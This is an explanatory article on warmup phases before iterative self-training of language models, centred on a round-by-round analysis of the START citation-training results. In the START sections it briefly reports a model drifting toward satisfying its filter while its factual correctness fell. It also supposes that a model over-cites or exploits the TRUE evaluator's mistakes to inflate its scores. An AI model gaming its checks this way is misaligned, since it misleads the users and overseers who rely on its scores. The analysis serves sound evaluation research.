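# Warmup Before Iterative Self-Training of Language Models

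## Training in rounds on a model's own outputs, and what a warmup phase adds

Iterative self-training is a way to improve a language model using text it has produced. Developers have the model answer a set of questions, discard the answers that fail some test, train the model on the rest, and repeat the process with the improved model. The method is appealing mostly because human-labeled data is expensive. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) cites one mathematics corpus that needed about 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps.

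Iterative self-training is weakest at the start, because a model that rarely answers correctly gives the first round little to train on. Some recipes therefore begin with a warmup phase, a short training stage that prepares the model to produce usable data. Whether warmup matters, and for how long, depends on how the training loop works.

### One round, step by step

A round is one cycle of generating answers, filtering or scoring them, and training on the result. The answers are generated by sampling, in which a language model picks each next piece of text partly at random, so eight attempts at the same question can produce eight different answers. A check then selects the answers that are good enough to learn from, and the share it accepts is the pass rate. Developers use the accepted answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs. The newly trained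 model generates the answers for the next round.

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) write the training step as maximising the sum of log π(a|x) over the kept pairs, where x is a question, a is an accepted answer and π(a|x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. Rejected answers do not appear in the sum.

Other recipes rank the answers instead of filtering them. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), each round sampled 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, scored them with a reward model (a second network that estimates how much people would like a response), and kept the best response to each prompt as a training example. Ranking always produces an example for each prompt, even when a strict check would reject all 32 responses, but the example is still bad if all 32 are bad.

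Rejected answers can also be useful for training. Preference optimisation trains a model to make a better output more likely than a worse one, so it needs pairs of outputs, which a round already produces when it samples many answers per question. *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces START, a system for teaching a model to cite its sources. Each round of START fine-tunes the model on the top-ranked answer, then runs preference optimisation on pairs of that answer and weaker ones.

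### Where recipes differ

Each round can start training from either the current model or the original pretrained one. Xiong and colleagues continue from the current model. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) return to the original model each time to avoid overfitting, and train it on the newest data. The evidence leans towards restarting from the original model, at least where data is scarce. In *LLM2LLM* (2024), a related loop that enlarges a small seed dataset round by round, restarting beat continuing by up to 9% in accuracy. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025), a model that continued from a fine-tuned checkpoint reached 96% of the performance of one that started from the base model. In an older machine translation experiment, *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation* (2019), the two approaches performed about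 equally.

If each round continues training the model from the previous round, the warmup's changes to the weights, good or bad, remain until later training overwrites them. If each round restarts from the original model instead, the warmup affects later rounds only through the data it helped to produce.

Each round's data can be added to the data from earlier rounds or replace it. In the *I-SHEEP* (2024) experiments on a 72-billion-parameter model, training on only the latest data in the third round worked better than training on the combined data from all rounds. Using several rounds also improves on a single large one, though not always by much. With the same pool of prompts, *SELF* (2023) reports 28.40% accuracy from one large round and 29.64% from three smaller ones.

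The questions are usually a fixed set, but a model can write its own. Sick and colleagues supply only topic names such as "Abstract Algebra", and the model writes both a question and an answer. Training treats this model-written answer, called a pseudo-label, as if it were correct. Their filter keeps a question only if the model reaches the same answer again in a fresh context and after a paraphrase. It also drops questions the model already gets right every time. Each round uses a new set of questions.

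How the model's outputs are checked probably matters most. The check can be a reference answer, a program that runs the code, a majority vote among the model's own answers, the model's confidence, or another model's judgement. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model being trained also supplies the feedback, after a first stage of fine-tuning on seed data. A reference answer or a code test stays the same as the model changes, but a majority vote depends on the model's current answers. If most of them contain the same mistake, the vote selects the wrong answer even when some samples are correct.

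### Reinforcement learning as the same loop with very short rounds

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and makes the rewarded ones more likely. When the reward is a yes-or-no check, this is nearly the loop above. The basic policy-gradient update averages r · ∇log π(a|x) over sampled answers, where r is the reward and ∇log π(a|x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make answer a more likely. If r is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, the rejected answers drop out, leaving supervised fine-tuning on the accepted ones. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that the two updates point in the same direction, and *RL's Razor* (2025) gives a similar derivation.

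Reinforcement learning and filtered fine-tuning differ in how soon their samples become outdated. Xiong and colleagues note that, strictly, the policy gradient requires new samples after every training step. A round of reinforcement learning is therefore one small batch, and a run contains hundreds of rounds. Filtered fine-tuning instead takes hundreds or thousands of steps on one batch.

Most current recipes also use the failed answers. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, the model answers each question several times. Each answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If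 all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared the two approaches on a synthetic counting task, using the same 73 prompts and the same check. Fine-tuning on one draw of filtered samples from the starting model scored 66.9%. Three rounds, each with samples from the latest model, scored 70.1%. GRPO, which refreshed its samples 300 times, scored 77.8%. Fresher samples may explain part of that gap, but GRPO also learned from failures, used a higher learning rate and drew more samples. Xiong and colleagues used about 860,000 mathematics problems, resampled in every iteration, and found a much smaller difference. Plain filtered fine-tuning scored 52.3%, rising to 56.1% with two technical corrections, while GRPO scored 56.3%.

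### The arithmetic of a sparse start

Let p be the chance that one sampled answer to a question passes the check, and let N be the number of samples. If the samples are independent, all of them fail with probability (1−p)^N, so the chance of at least one usable answer is 1−(1−p)^N. Researchers report these quantities as pass@1, the chance that one sample is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct.

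Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions and eight samples for each.

| | p = 1% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a usable answer to a given question | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| Questions with at least one usable answer | about 77 | about 983 |
| Accepted answers out of 8,000 | about 80 | about 3,200 |
| Samples per question needed for a 98.3% chance | about 407 | 8 |

The last row shows that without a warmup, reaching the same coverage takes roughly fifty times as many sampled answers.

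The 1% column is also too optimistic, because it is calculated as if all questions were equally hard. If 100 of the 1,000 questions instead have a pass rate of 9.1% and the other 900 have a pass rate of 0.1%, the average is still 1% and the expected yield is still 80 accepted answers. But about 73 of them come from the 100 easier questions, and only about 61 questions have any usable answer. The first round would therefore train the model mostly on questions it could already sometimes answer.

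Chaudhry's data is also skewed toward easier questions. Hard questions made up 34 of the 100 in the mixed set, but with 192 samples per question they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers. Five questions had no correct samples. The data was skewed even though about 41% of all samples ended up in the training set. A higher pass rate gives a round more training data but does not by itself balance it. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) use the term "Matthew effect" for the way repeated rounds can concentrate successes on easy examples and leave few for hard ones.

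Reinforcement learning can fail to get started when the model rarely earns a reward at first. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was beyond the model, so every answer in every group was wrong, every advantage was zero, and training for longer would not have helped.

### Kinds of warmup

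A warmup is meant to raise p before the first round. In START, the measured first-round pass rate was 42.5% with a warmup and 3.24% without one. Warmups differ mainly in where their data come from.

People can supply all or part of the signal for choosing which outputs to train on. For *CORE* (2026), a system that grades how relevant shop listings are to a search, human annotators supplied only the labels. The developers sampled ten reasoning traces per item and kept those whose final label matched the annotator's.

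More commonly, the warmup data comes from a different, stronger model, which makes the warmup a form of distillation. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) describes a typical case, in which the model first imitates a stronger expert and then moves on to reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), however, a small model warmed up on an expert's solutions earned more reward during reinforcement learning than one without a warmup, but did no better on held-out tasks. The researchers suspect that it had copied patterns specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then amplified.

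The model itself can produce the warmup examples if good ones are made easier to generate. In START's warmup, the model writes an answer first and then the documents it will cite, so the citations are right by construction. *ReToolSQL* (2026) uses hints instead. It selected database questions on which all 16 sampled attempts had failed, generated new attempts with privileged information in the prompt, and kept those that returned the right result. This focuses the warmup on questions where p is close to zero, which a general collection of good examples may miss.

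Developers can also warm up a model without examples by first rewarding something easier, such as putting the answer in the right format, and requiring correctness later. Verma warns that a model can earn the full format reward while its accuracy stays at zero. In Chaudhry's control run, which rewarded only format, accuracy on single most-likely answers fell from 67.3% to 63.7%, but the average accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose from 42.5% to 60.3%. Since a self-training loop trains on sampled answers, better formatting alone might improve its training data, although Chaudhry did not test that.

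Many warmups mix these sources. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek gathered thousands of long worked solutions by prompting models and collecting readable outputs from an earlier model, then had people clean up the results.

Researchers usually test whether a warmup helped with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure its contribution. In *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026), which trains a model to use image tools and correct itself, reinforcement learning alone scored 75.34% on a visual benchmark, the warmup alone 77.89%, and the two together 83.83%. On a counting benchmark the three scores were much closer, at 71.98%, 72.41% and 74.92%. A warmup's training curve is weaker evidence because, as Verma points out, a model can become very good at predicting the next word of someone else's solution and still produce garbage when it has to write one unaided.

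### Three confusing names

Many training runs also use learning-rate warmup, which gradually raises the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights, over the first steps. Unlike a warmup phase, it doesn't change the data, and any training run can use it. *ReasonSTL* (2026) uses both. It starts with a short round of supervised fine-tuning to teach the output format, then raises the learning rate gradually over the first 20 steps of reinforcement learning.

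In its general sense, warm-starting means beginning a training run from weights produced by earlier training. A loop that continues from the previous round's model warm-starts every round, whether or not a warmup phase came first. Some papers, including ReToolSQL, use "warm start" to mean the warmup phase specifically.

"Cold start" usually refers to the warmup phase, although it sounds like the opposite. The DeepSeek-R1 report explains the extra data as a way to prevent the "early unstable cold start phase" of reinforcement learning. The term then came to describe the remedy, so "cold-start data" are the examples used in a warmup phase, and "with cold start" means with warmup. However, in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), a study of hateful and propagandistic memes, the "cold-start" run is the one without warmup.

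### Stall, drift and collapse

A loop stalls when further rounds bring no improvement. It drifts when the training data or the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers wanted over several rounds. It collapses when accuracy or variety falls sharply after earlier gains.

The sparse-start arithmetic predicts only an early stall. A loop with plenty of accepted answers can still drift if enough of them are wrong. Sick and colleagues guard against drift by taking training targets from a running average of the model's recent weights, so one bad batch cannot change the targets much.

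A stall can be hard to identify because a flat curve has more than one possible cause. One of Verma's runs on grade-school mathematics levelled off at 94–95%, where little room for improvement remained. Another run, on hard competition problems, showed zero reward on about 70% of its steps, and it seemed so unproductive that Verma drafted the order to stop it. The model was still improving on the remaining steps, where some answers in a group were right and others wrong.

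## START: three rounds with and without warmup

Huang and colleagues tested whether a warmup prevents an early stall by running the same training loop with and without one and scoring both models after every round. They used START, their citation-training system, which they presented at the natural language processing conference EMNLP in 2024. They expected the run without a warmup to stagnate for lack of well-cited answers to train on.

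In START's task, the model receives a question and several documents, and must write an answer that cites by number the documents supporting each statement. The experiments used the base version of Llama-2-13B, which has no instruction training, and three test sets. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions whose answers must cover several readings, such as who first recorded "Sound of Silence". ELI5 contains open-ended questions, such as how so much trash ends up in the ocean. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning, such as whether the Curiosity rover outlived its expected lifespan.

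### Building the warmup data backwards

A weak model struggles to find the document that supports a claim, but it can easily write a document that contains a given claim. START's warmup data comes from working in that direction, in five steps:

1. The model answers a question from memory, in at most five statements and without citations.
2. It splits the answer into atomic claims, each holding one piece of information.
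3. The pipeline groups the claims into sets at random, to imitate an answer that draws on several sources.
4. The model writes a document of about 100 words for each set. The pipeline then adds documents from other questions as distractors.
5. The pipeline goes back to the original answer and labels each statement with the document that contains its claims.

For example, the model might answer a question about trash in the ocean by writing that rain washes litter into streams and that rivers carry it to the sea. It would then write one document about rain and litter and another about rivers, and the finished example would cite each document after the matching statement.

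The facts in these examples can still be wrong. If the model misremembers something in step 1, it writes a document that repeats the mistake, but the citation is still correct. The warmup therefore teaches the model to match statements to documents but gives it no new knowledge.

Huang and colleagues built 5,000 examples this way, using the base model with two demonstrations in each prompt. In an automatic check, the cited documents fully supported 92.3% of the statements, and 94.1% of the statements had no irrelevant citations. The warmup used only 20% of the examples, or about 1,000, for two passes, which is about 31 training steps at 64 examples per step. The researchers kept it short so that the model would not overfit to the synthetic answers and would still produce varied ones later.

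### Scoring and training in each round

Each round begins with rejection sampling. The model writes several answers to every question in the synthetic set, and a filter uses three scores to reject the poor ones.

*Attributability* is the share of statements in the answer that the cited documents support, as determined by TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model that classifies whether one text implies another. *Comprehensiveness* is the share of claims in the synthetic reference answer that the new answer also contains. *Robustness* is the probability the model assigns to the answer given only the relevant documents, divided by the probability it assigns given all the documents, including the distractors. A value near 1 means that the distractors make little difference.

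The scores combine into one reward:

reward = 1[attributability = 1] × comprehensiveness / robustness

The first factor is 1 if every statement has full support and 0 otherwise, so one unsupported statement gives the answer a reward of zero. Suppose one fully supported answer covers 80% of the reference claims with a robustness of 1.0, and another covers all of them with a robustness of 1.6. Their rewards are 0.8 and about 0.63, so the less complete answer ranks higher. START also requires a comprehensiveness of at least 0.8.

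Dividing by a robustness below 1 raises the reward, and robustness is below 1 when the distractors made the answer more likely. This is often true of answers that cite a distractor, because the model is less likely to write that citation when the document is missing. As printed, the formula can therefore favour citing distractors, which it is meant to discourage.

The model trains on the top-ranked answers for three passes and then goes through preference optimisation. Some pairs set the top-ranked answer against one that has good support but leaves a lot out. Others set it against one that covers a lot with poor support. The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

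−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from just after the fine-tuning step. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the better answer, relative to the frozen copy.

The run without a warmup skips about the first 31 steps. It apparently still uses the synthetic questions, documents and reference claims in its rounds, since the scores depend on them. The ablation therefore measures the effect of training on the warmup data, while both runs benefit from having it.

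### Results by round

Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited documents fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that are not irrelevant. Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Correctness is a separate measure. For ASQA, it is the share of reference short answers that appear word for word in the response; for ELI5, it is the share of reference claims that the response implies; and for StrategyQA, it is accuracy.

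Each cell gives the score with warmup first and without warmup second.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate (%) | 42.5 / 3.24 | 90.2 / 41.2 | 95.9 / 83.8 |
| ASQA citation F1 | 72.0 / 34.4 | 78.5 / 54.6 | 80.0 / 62.4 |
| ELI5 citation F1 | 48.9 / 14.4 | 65.3 / 24.7 | 65.6 / 42.2 |
| StrategyQA citation F1 | 46.4 / 17.6 | 53.0 / 32.8 | 58.2 / 41.9 |
| ASQA correctness | 42.2 / 35.7 | 42.9 / 33.5 | 44.2 / 28.6 |
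| ELI5 correctness | 11.3 / 12.1 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 9.6 / 6.4 |
| StrategyQA accuracy | 73.4 / 65.9 | 72.7 / 69.0 | 69.6 / 70.4 |

The pass rate describes the model at the start of a round, because sampling comes before training, while the other rows describe the model at the end of the round.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the warmup prevents early stagnation, and that the model without it shows "only modest improvements" over the rounds. The first-round results fit this conclusion. Only 3.24% of the base model's answers passed the filter. After a round of training on them, its citation F1 on ASQA was 34.4, compared with 38.9 for the untrained model with two examples in its prompt.

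The run without a warmup was still behind after three rounds, but it had not stalled. From round one to round three, it gained 28 points on ASQA while the warmed-up run gained 8, so the gap between them shrank from 37.6 points to 17.6. The gap also shrank on StrategyQA, from 28.8 points to 16.3. On ELI5, it widened to 40.6 points in round two, then fell to 23.4 in round three. In the last round, the run without a warmup gained between 8 and 18 points on every test set, while the warmed-up run had nearly levelled off on ASQA and ELI5.

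It is unclear whether the model without warmup would have caught up with more rounds. On ASQA it gained 20.2 points and then 7.8. If later gains kept shrinking in the same proportion, its score would level off at about 67, well short of 80. But two gains are too few for a reliable forecast, and on ELI5 the second gain was larger than the first. *Thinking Without Words* (2026), which trains a model to reason in a small vocabulary of new, initially meaningless tokens, leaves a similar question open. Reinforcement learning without a warmup produced a less natural pattern of token use, but the researchers say more samples and training might have had the same effect as the warmup.

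### The argument from scarce training signal

The case for warmup as a cure for early scarcity has a mathematical form. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, treat each round as fine-tuning on the accepted answers to n questions. Let x be the model's average reward before the round, which equals the pass rate if the check is simply right or wrong. The round then has about nx examples, and the error from learning on a finite sample shrinks roughly as 1/√(nx). Under their assumptions, the reward after the round is, with high probability, at least

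F(x) = 1 − γ − c_δν / (c√(x − c_δ′ν)), with ν = 1/√n.

Here γ is the share of questions that may be far harder than average, and c limits how much harder than average the others can be. The constants c_δ and c_δ′ depend on the guarantee's confidence level, and c_δ also depends on how many different models the training could produce. Without the small terms, the bound is F(x) = 1 − k/√x, where k gets smaller as the number of questions grows.

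With k = 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, a model that starts at 42.5% has guaranteed rewards of 69%, 76% and 77% after rounds one, two and three. For a model that starts at 5%, the guaranteed rewards are 11%, 38% and 68%, and they eventually approach the same 77%. If a model starts below about 4.4%, the bound gets worse each round and guarantees no progress. A warmup could therefore lift a model over this threshold, or help a model already above it reach the same plateau sooner.

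START's pass rates look like the second case. The gap between the runs grew from 39 points to 49 and then shrank to 12, and the gap in the example above also widens before it closes. The model that started at 3.24% reached 41.2% after one round, so it did not start below any threshold that mattered. The guarantees are only lower bounds, though, and a real loop can do much better.

The shortage may also have been less severe than the 3.24% figure makes it seem. If the model wrote eight answers per question and all questions were equally hard, about 1,160 of the 5,000 questions would have at least one acceptable answer, slightly more than the number of warmup examples. The true number would be lower if, as is likely, the successes were concentrated on easy questions. START also reports results for synthetic sets of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 questions. More data improved the citations, but the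 1,000-question version was still competitive after three rounds, so the method can apparently work with fairly little synthetic data.

Two other papers show a clear shortage of usable training examples. In *Agentic-DPO* (2026), which trains small models to use software tools, removing the supervised warmup cut accuracy to 0.0% on both models tested. The parser rejected every output as badly formatted, so the preference training had no usable outputs to learn from. In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (2025), one 1.5-billion-parameter model made no progress with minimal sampling because its first round produced no corrections that improved an answer.

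Sampling more attempts fixed that second failure without a warmup, but more samples do not help if the model effectively never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that denser rewards and bonuses for variety failed to start learning on a graph-search task that the base model never solved. Adding easier problems to the training set worked, with no change to the algorithm.

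A warmup can speed up training considerably when correct answers are rare but possible. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports training curves for a task in which the model had a small chance of passing every test for a problem. In one run, the model earned credit for each test it passed during the first 100 steps, and after that only for passing all of them. Its performance improved faster and more steadily than in a run where it had to pass every test from the start.

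The warmup examples need not be very good, either. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) builds them by chaining skills that a model already has. To make an example of several string operations in a row, it feeds the model's predicted output for one operation into the next. Errors can accumulate along the chain, but a short warmup on these examples still sped up reinforcement learning. START's pipeline similarly assembles a task the model does badly from smaller tasks it can do.

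### What the shortage does not explain

Comparing rounds with similar pass rates separates the effect of the supply of accepted answers from the warmup's other effects. The run without a warmup started round two with a pass rate of 41.2%, close to the 42.5% at which the warmed-up run started round one. If a shortage of accepted answers fully explained the difference between the runs, these two rounds should have produced similar models.

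Citation F1 on ASQA was 54.6 without the warmup and 72.0 with it. On ELI5 the scores were 24.7 and 48.9, and on StrategyQA 32.8 and 46.4. One round later the pass rates were again fairly close, at 83.8% and 90.2%, but the citation F1 gaps were still 16, 23 and 11 points. In each of these comparisons, the run without a warmup had trained for one more round. The warmup therefore raised the pass rate about as much as one extra round of training did, but it improved citation quality by more than an extra round did.

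The most likely reason is that the accepted answers differed in quality between the two runs. By round three on ASQA, citation recall was 76.2 with the warmup and 67.3 without it, a gap of 9 points. Precision was 84.2 with the warmup and 58.2 without it, a gap of 26 points. On ELI5, the precision gap was also larger, at about twice the recall gap. The model without a warmup had learned to support most of its statements, but it cited many unnecessary documents.

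START's filter does little to prevent excessive citation. Attributability depends only on whether the cited documents together support a statement, so it doesn't penalize an extra citation, and the robustness term may even favour one. The warmup examples contain very few irrelevant citations, and a model that learns this habit from them can keep it in later rounds. Without warmup, a model can get a high pass rate by citing too much. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it accounts for both the high pass rate and the low precision.

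Early imbalances in a loop's data can also last. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tracked how often each question supplied training examples in a self-training loop. Across six datasets, 72.4% of the questions that began in the least-trained quarter were still there three rounds later. If the first 3.24% of accepted answers in START came from unusual questions or had an unusual style, later rounds might have corrected this only slowly.

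### Rising pass rate, falling correctness

Without a warmup, the decline in correctness is more worrying than the slow start. ASQA correctness fell from 35.7 to 33.5 to 28.6 over the three rounds, ending below the 35.2 that the base model reached with prompting alone, while the pass rate climbed from 3.24% to 83.8%. The model drifted, becoming much better at satisfying the filter while its answers contained fewer of the correct facts. With the warmup, ASQA correctness rose slightly, to 44.2, so the gap between the runs grew from 6.5 points to 15.6 even as the citation gap shrank.

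The filter doesn't check whether an answer is true. The comprehensiveness score compares the answer with a reference that the model wrote from memory, and the attributability score compares it with documents the model wrote to fit that reference. On real questions, a model can score well on citations by making only the safest statements that a document supports and omitting the facts the question asked for.

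The warmup did not remove this problem. ELI5 correctness fell in both runs, from 11.3 to 9.6 with the warmup and from 12.1 to 6.4 without it. StrategyQA accuracy fell from 73.4% to 69.6% with the warmup and rose from 65.9% to 70.4% without it. The final 0.8-point difference is about four of 490 questions, so the two runs ended level. A general claim that warmup protects correctness would depend mostly on the ASQA results.

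Preference optimisation may be part of the cause. In another ablation, START kept the warmup but trained only on the top-ranked answers. This version's correctness on ASQA stayed between 39.8 and 40.7 over the three rounds, and its correctness on ELI5 finished at 11.9, above the full system's. Its citations were much worse, with a final F1 of 57.0 on ASQA, 25.7 on ELI5 and 32.4 on StrategyQA.

Those final scores are also lower than those of the run without a warmup. In round one, removing the warmup hurt citation quality more than removing preference optimisation did on all three test sets, but by round two, removing preference optimisation hurt more on all three. *PromptCoT 2.0* (2025), which trains a model to write practice problems for other models, has a similar result. Removing its cold-start stage lowered scores moderately across six benchmarks, and removing the iterative refinement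 that followed lowered them the most.

### A warmup that made test scores worse

Before its first round, the warmed-up model cited sources worse than the base model did with two examples in its prompt. Its citation F1 was 23.5 on ASQA (compared with 38.9 for the base model), 10.0 on ELI5 (compared with 16.5) and 9.5 on StrategyQA (compared with 25.4). Yet 42.5% of the warmed-up model's answers passed START's strict filter, which requires full support for every statement.

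Huang and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning alone is a poor way to teach a model to combine several sources. The choice of questions probably matters too. The pass rates were measured on the synthetic question set. The warmup had already trained the model on a fifth of these questions, and the rest have the same form. The model wrote the set's documents to supply the needed claims, so they state those claims plainly. The test documents come from Wikipedia and a large web collection, and their relevant facts are harder to pick out. A pass rate of 42.5% therefore shows that the model could produce training data for the loop, but it overstates how well the model could cite in practice.

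The first round without a warmup had much the same effect. It raised the pass rate from 3.24% to 41.2% and left citation scores on the test sets below those of plain prompting. Both models seem to have learned the form of the synthetic task first and improved on real documents only in the next round.

More training on the warmup data did not help much. In a control experiment, the developers trained one model on the synthetic examples for up to ten passes and another for two passes followed by one round of self-training. The first model's citation quality rose slowly over the ten passes but never reached the second's. START's gains therefore do not come simply from seeing the synthetic data more often. The experiment does not show which part of a round is responsible, since each round combines newly sampled answers, filtering by TRUE and preference optimisation.

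### How far the comparison can be trusted

The warmed-up run had more training, and a fair comparison would give both runs the same amount. The warmup is a small part of the difference, because it takes 31 steps, while three passes over 5,000 accepted answers take about 234. The run without a warmup had fewer accepted answers in round one, so its first round was probably much shorter. A fourth round for that run would have been an informative control.

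TRUE filters answers during training and also scores citation quality afterwards. If the model learned to exploit TRUE's mistakes, its citation scores would rise without any real improvement, and the run with more accepted answers would have had more opportunity to learn this. Two annotators checked 30 of the final system's answers by hand and found that the cited documents fully supported 76.2% of the statements, against 68.5% for ChatGPT, but they did not check any answers from the run without a warmup. ASQA correctness, which is measured by exact matching, is therefore the best evidence independent of TRUE for a lasting difference.

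Each score also appears to come from a single training run. By contrast, *MedEvo* (2026), a three-round loop for medical questions, was run three times. Its average accuracy rose from 65.57% to 67.22%, 67.41% and 69.09% over the three rounds, with standard deviations of about 0.2 points between runs. The gain in round two was about the size of that variation, but the gain in round three was far larger. START's citation gaps are probably too large to be due to chance, but its smaller changes, such as ELI5's rise from 65.3 to 65.6, could easily be noise. *Phantom Gains* (2026) goes further by comparing each round with the fluctuations of a model that receives no training.

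Some of START's questions may also never yield a usable answer, which its average pass rate would not show. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) warmed up models on 1,000 medical solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then sampled ten answers to each of roughly 8,300 other questions. Their warmed-up 7-billion-parameter model gave no correct answer to more than 500 of those questions.

### A later comparison in which the gap widened

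Later work has not settled how best to warm up a model for citation. *SelfCite* (2025) trains models to cite individual passages, using the model's own probabilities as the reward for preference optimisation. The paper describes its attempt to make the preceding supervised stage work without outside labels as "still preliminary".

The closest later round-by-round comparison is on a different task: writing emails, abstracts, reviews and posts in a particular user's style. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* first trained a 2-billion-parameter model to summarise the user's preferences and then write the text, using example summaries written by a 7-billion-parameter model. It compared the 2-billion-parameter model with one that went through the same kind of self-training but wrote the text directly.

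As with START, the model given the warmup scored slightly lower at first. It averaged 0.3905 after the reasoning warmup, compared with 0.3976 for the model given ordinary fine-tuning, a difference that was not statistically significant. After one round, the warmed-up model led on all four tasks. Its average lead then grew with each round, unlike START's citation gap, and after three rounds it averaged 0.4554, compared with 0.4274 for the other model.

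The growing lead is more striking because every round restarted from the original model, but the two runs differed in more than their warmup. One model wrote out its reasoning in every round and at test time, and the other never did. Responses with written reasoning can vary in more ways, which gave each round more to select from, and this alone could have widened the gap.

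## Measuring whether a round or a warmup changed anything

Many effects of a round or a warmup, including some of START's, are only a few points, and a model's scores can move that much without any training. *Phantom Gains* ran three rounds of self-training on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and measured this movement by putting an untrained copy through the same evaluation. Anything the untrained copy appears to learn or lose is measurement error. The study did not test a warmup, but the same control would work for one.

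### The frozen control and the ledger

The main runs differed in where their training solutions came from. One followed STaR and kept the model's own solutions that reached the known answer. Another kept the model's solutions that agreed with a majority vote over eight samples. A third used solutions from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. This distillation run was a positive control. The researchers expected it to produce a real gain, so they could use it to check that their method detected one. Each round drew on 256 math problems.

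To detect forgetting, the researchers built a test of 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved about half the time. These problems switch easily between solved and unsolved, so the test is sensitive, but it overstates how much a model would forget on an ordinary mix of problems.

At each checkpoint, the model answers every problem 128 times, and its solve rate is the share of correct answers. A ledger then marks the problem as solved if the rate is at least 0.59 and as unsolved if it is below 0.41. In between, the problem keeps its previous status. The limits come from

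0.5 ± 2√(0.25/128) ≈ 0.5 ± 0.09,

where the square root is the standard error of a solve rate near one half. A problem therefore has to move further than ordinary sampling noise before its status changes. Before round one there is no previous status, so the cutoff is simply 0.5.

The corruption-to-learning ratio summarises the ledger:

ratio = (problems solved at the start and unsolved at the end) / (problems unsolved at the start and solved at the end)

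A ratio above 1 means that the model lost more problems than it learned.

### Changes in a model that never trained

Many before-and-after comparisons use a single answer per problem, with the model always choosing the likeliest next token, but the results aren't repeatable. On 200 MATH-500 problems, the untrained model seemed to learn 6 problems and lose 9 between two evaluations, or 1.5 losses per gain. One of the "lost" problems had a solve rate of 89.8% both times. The solve-rate ledger showed one loss and no gains on the same problems.

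Most of these false changes came from the server, whose results can vary slightly depending on how it batches requests. Between evaluations, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed with 64 requests in progress at once, and 4 changed with one request at a time.

Rarely solved problems create a different error. A common test for new abilities counts the problems that a model failed in every sample before training and solved at least once afterwards. When the untrained model was compared with itself, this test counted 7 of 25 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, as new, each because of one lucky sample. Requiring two correct samples removed all seven, but across 110 such comparisons, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of the eligible problems as new.

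The researchers replaced the rule with a statistical test. They pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, or 1,408 samples per problem, and checked whether the trained model's 128 samples had a significantly higher share of correct answers. When they held out each untrained evaluation in turn and tested it as if it came from a trained model, the test detected no gains.

Longer answers can also make a model seem to have lost ability. The distilled model picked up its teacher's wordy style, and the share of its answers cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. By the end it had apparently lost 177 problems, more than either self-trained model. Among answers that finished, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, although answers to easier problems may be more likely to finish. A warmup on long worked solutions could cause the same apparent loss.

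### How much results vary between runs

A seed is the number that sets a run's random choices, such as the order of the training data. On a shared set of 175 problems, the majority-vote method gave ratios of 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33 with three different seeds. The first run alone would have suggested that the method adds more than it destroys, and either of the others would have suggested the opposite. STaR's ratios varied less, at 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45.

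The three majority-vote runs changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If two versions of a recipe both varied that much, the difference between their three-run averages would have a standard error of about 2.9 points. A real 3-point gain from a warmup could easily go unnoticed, or a gain of that size could appear by chance.

Evaluation adds its own variation. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each and found that pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Scores were least stable on small tests; one question on a 30-question AIME exam is worth 3.3 points. They also found that the gains reported for several small models trained with reinforcement learning fell within the range of the starting model's scores. They recommend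 averaging at least ten evaluations.

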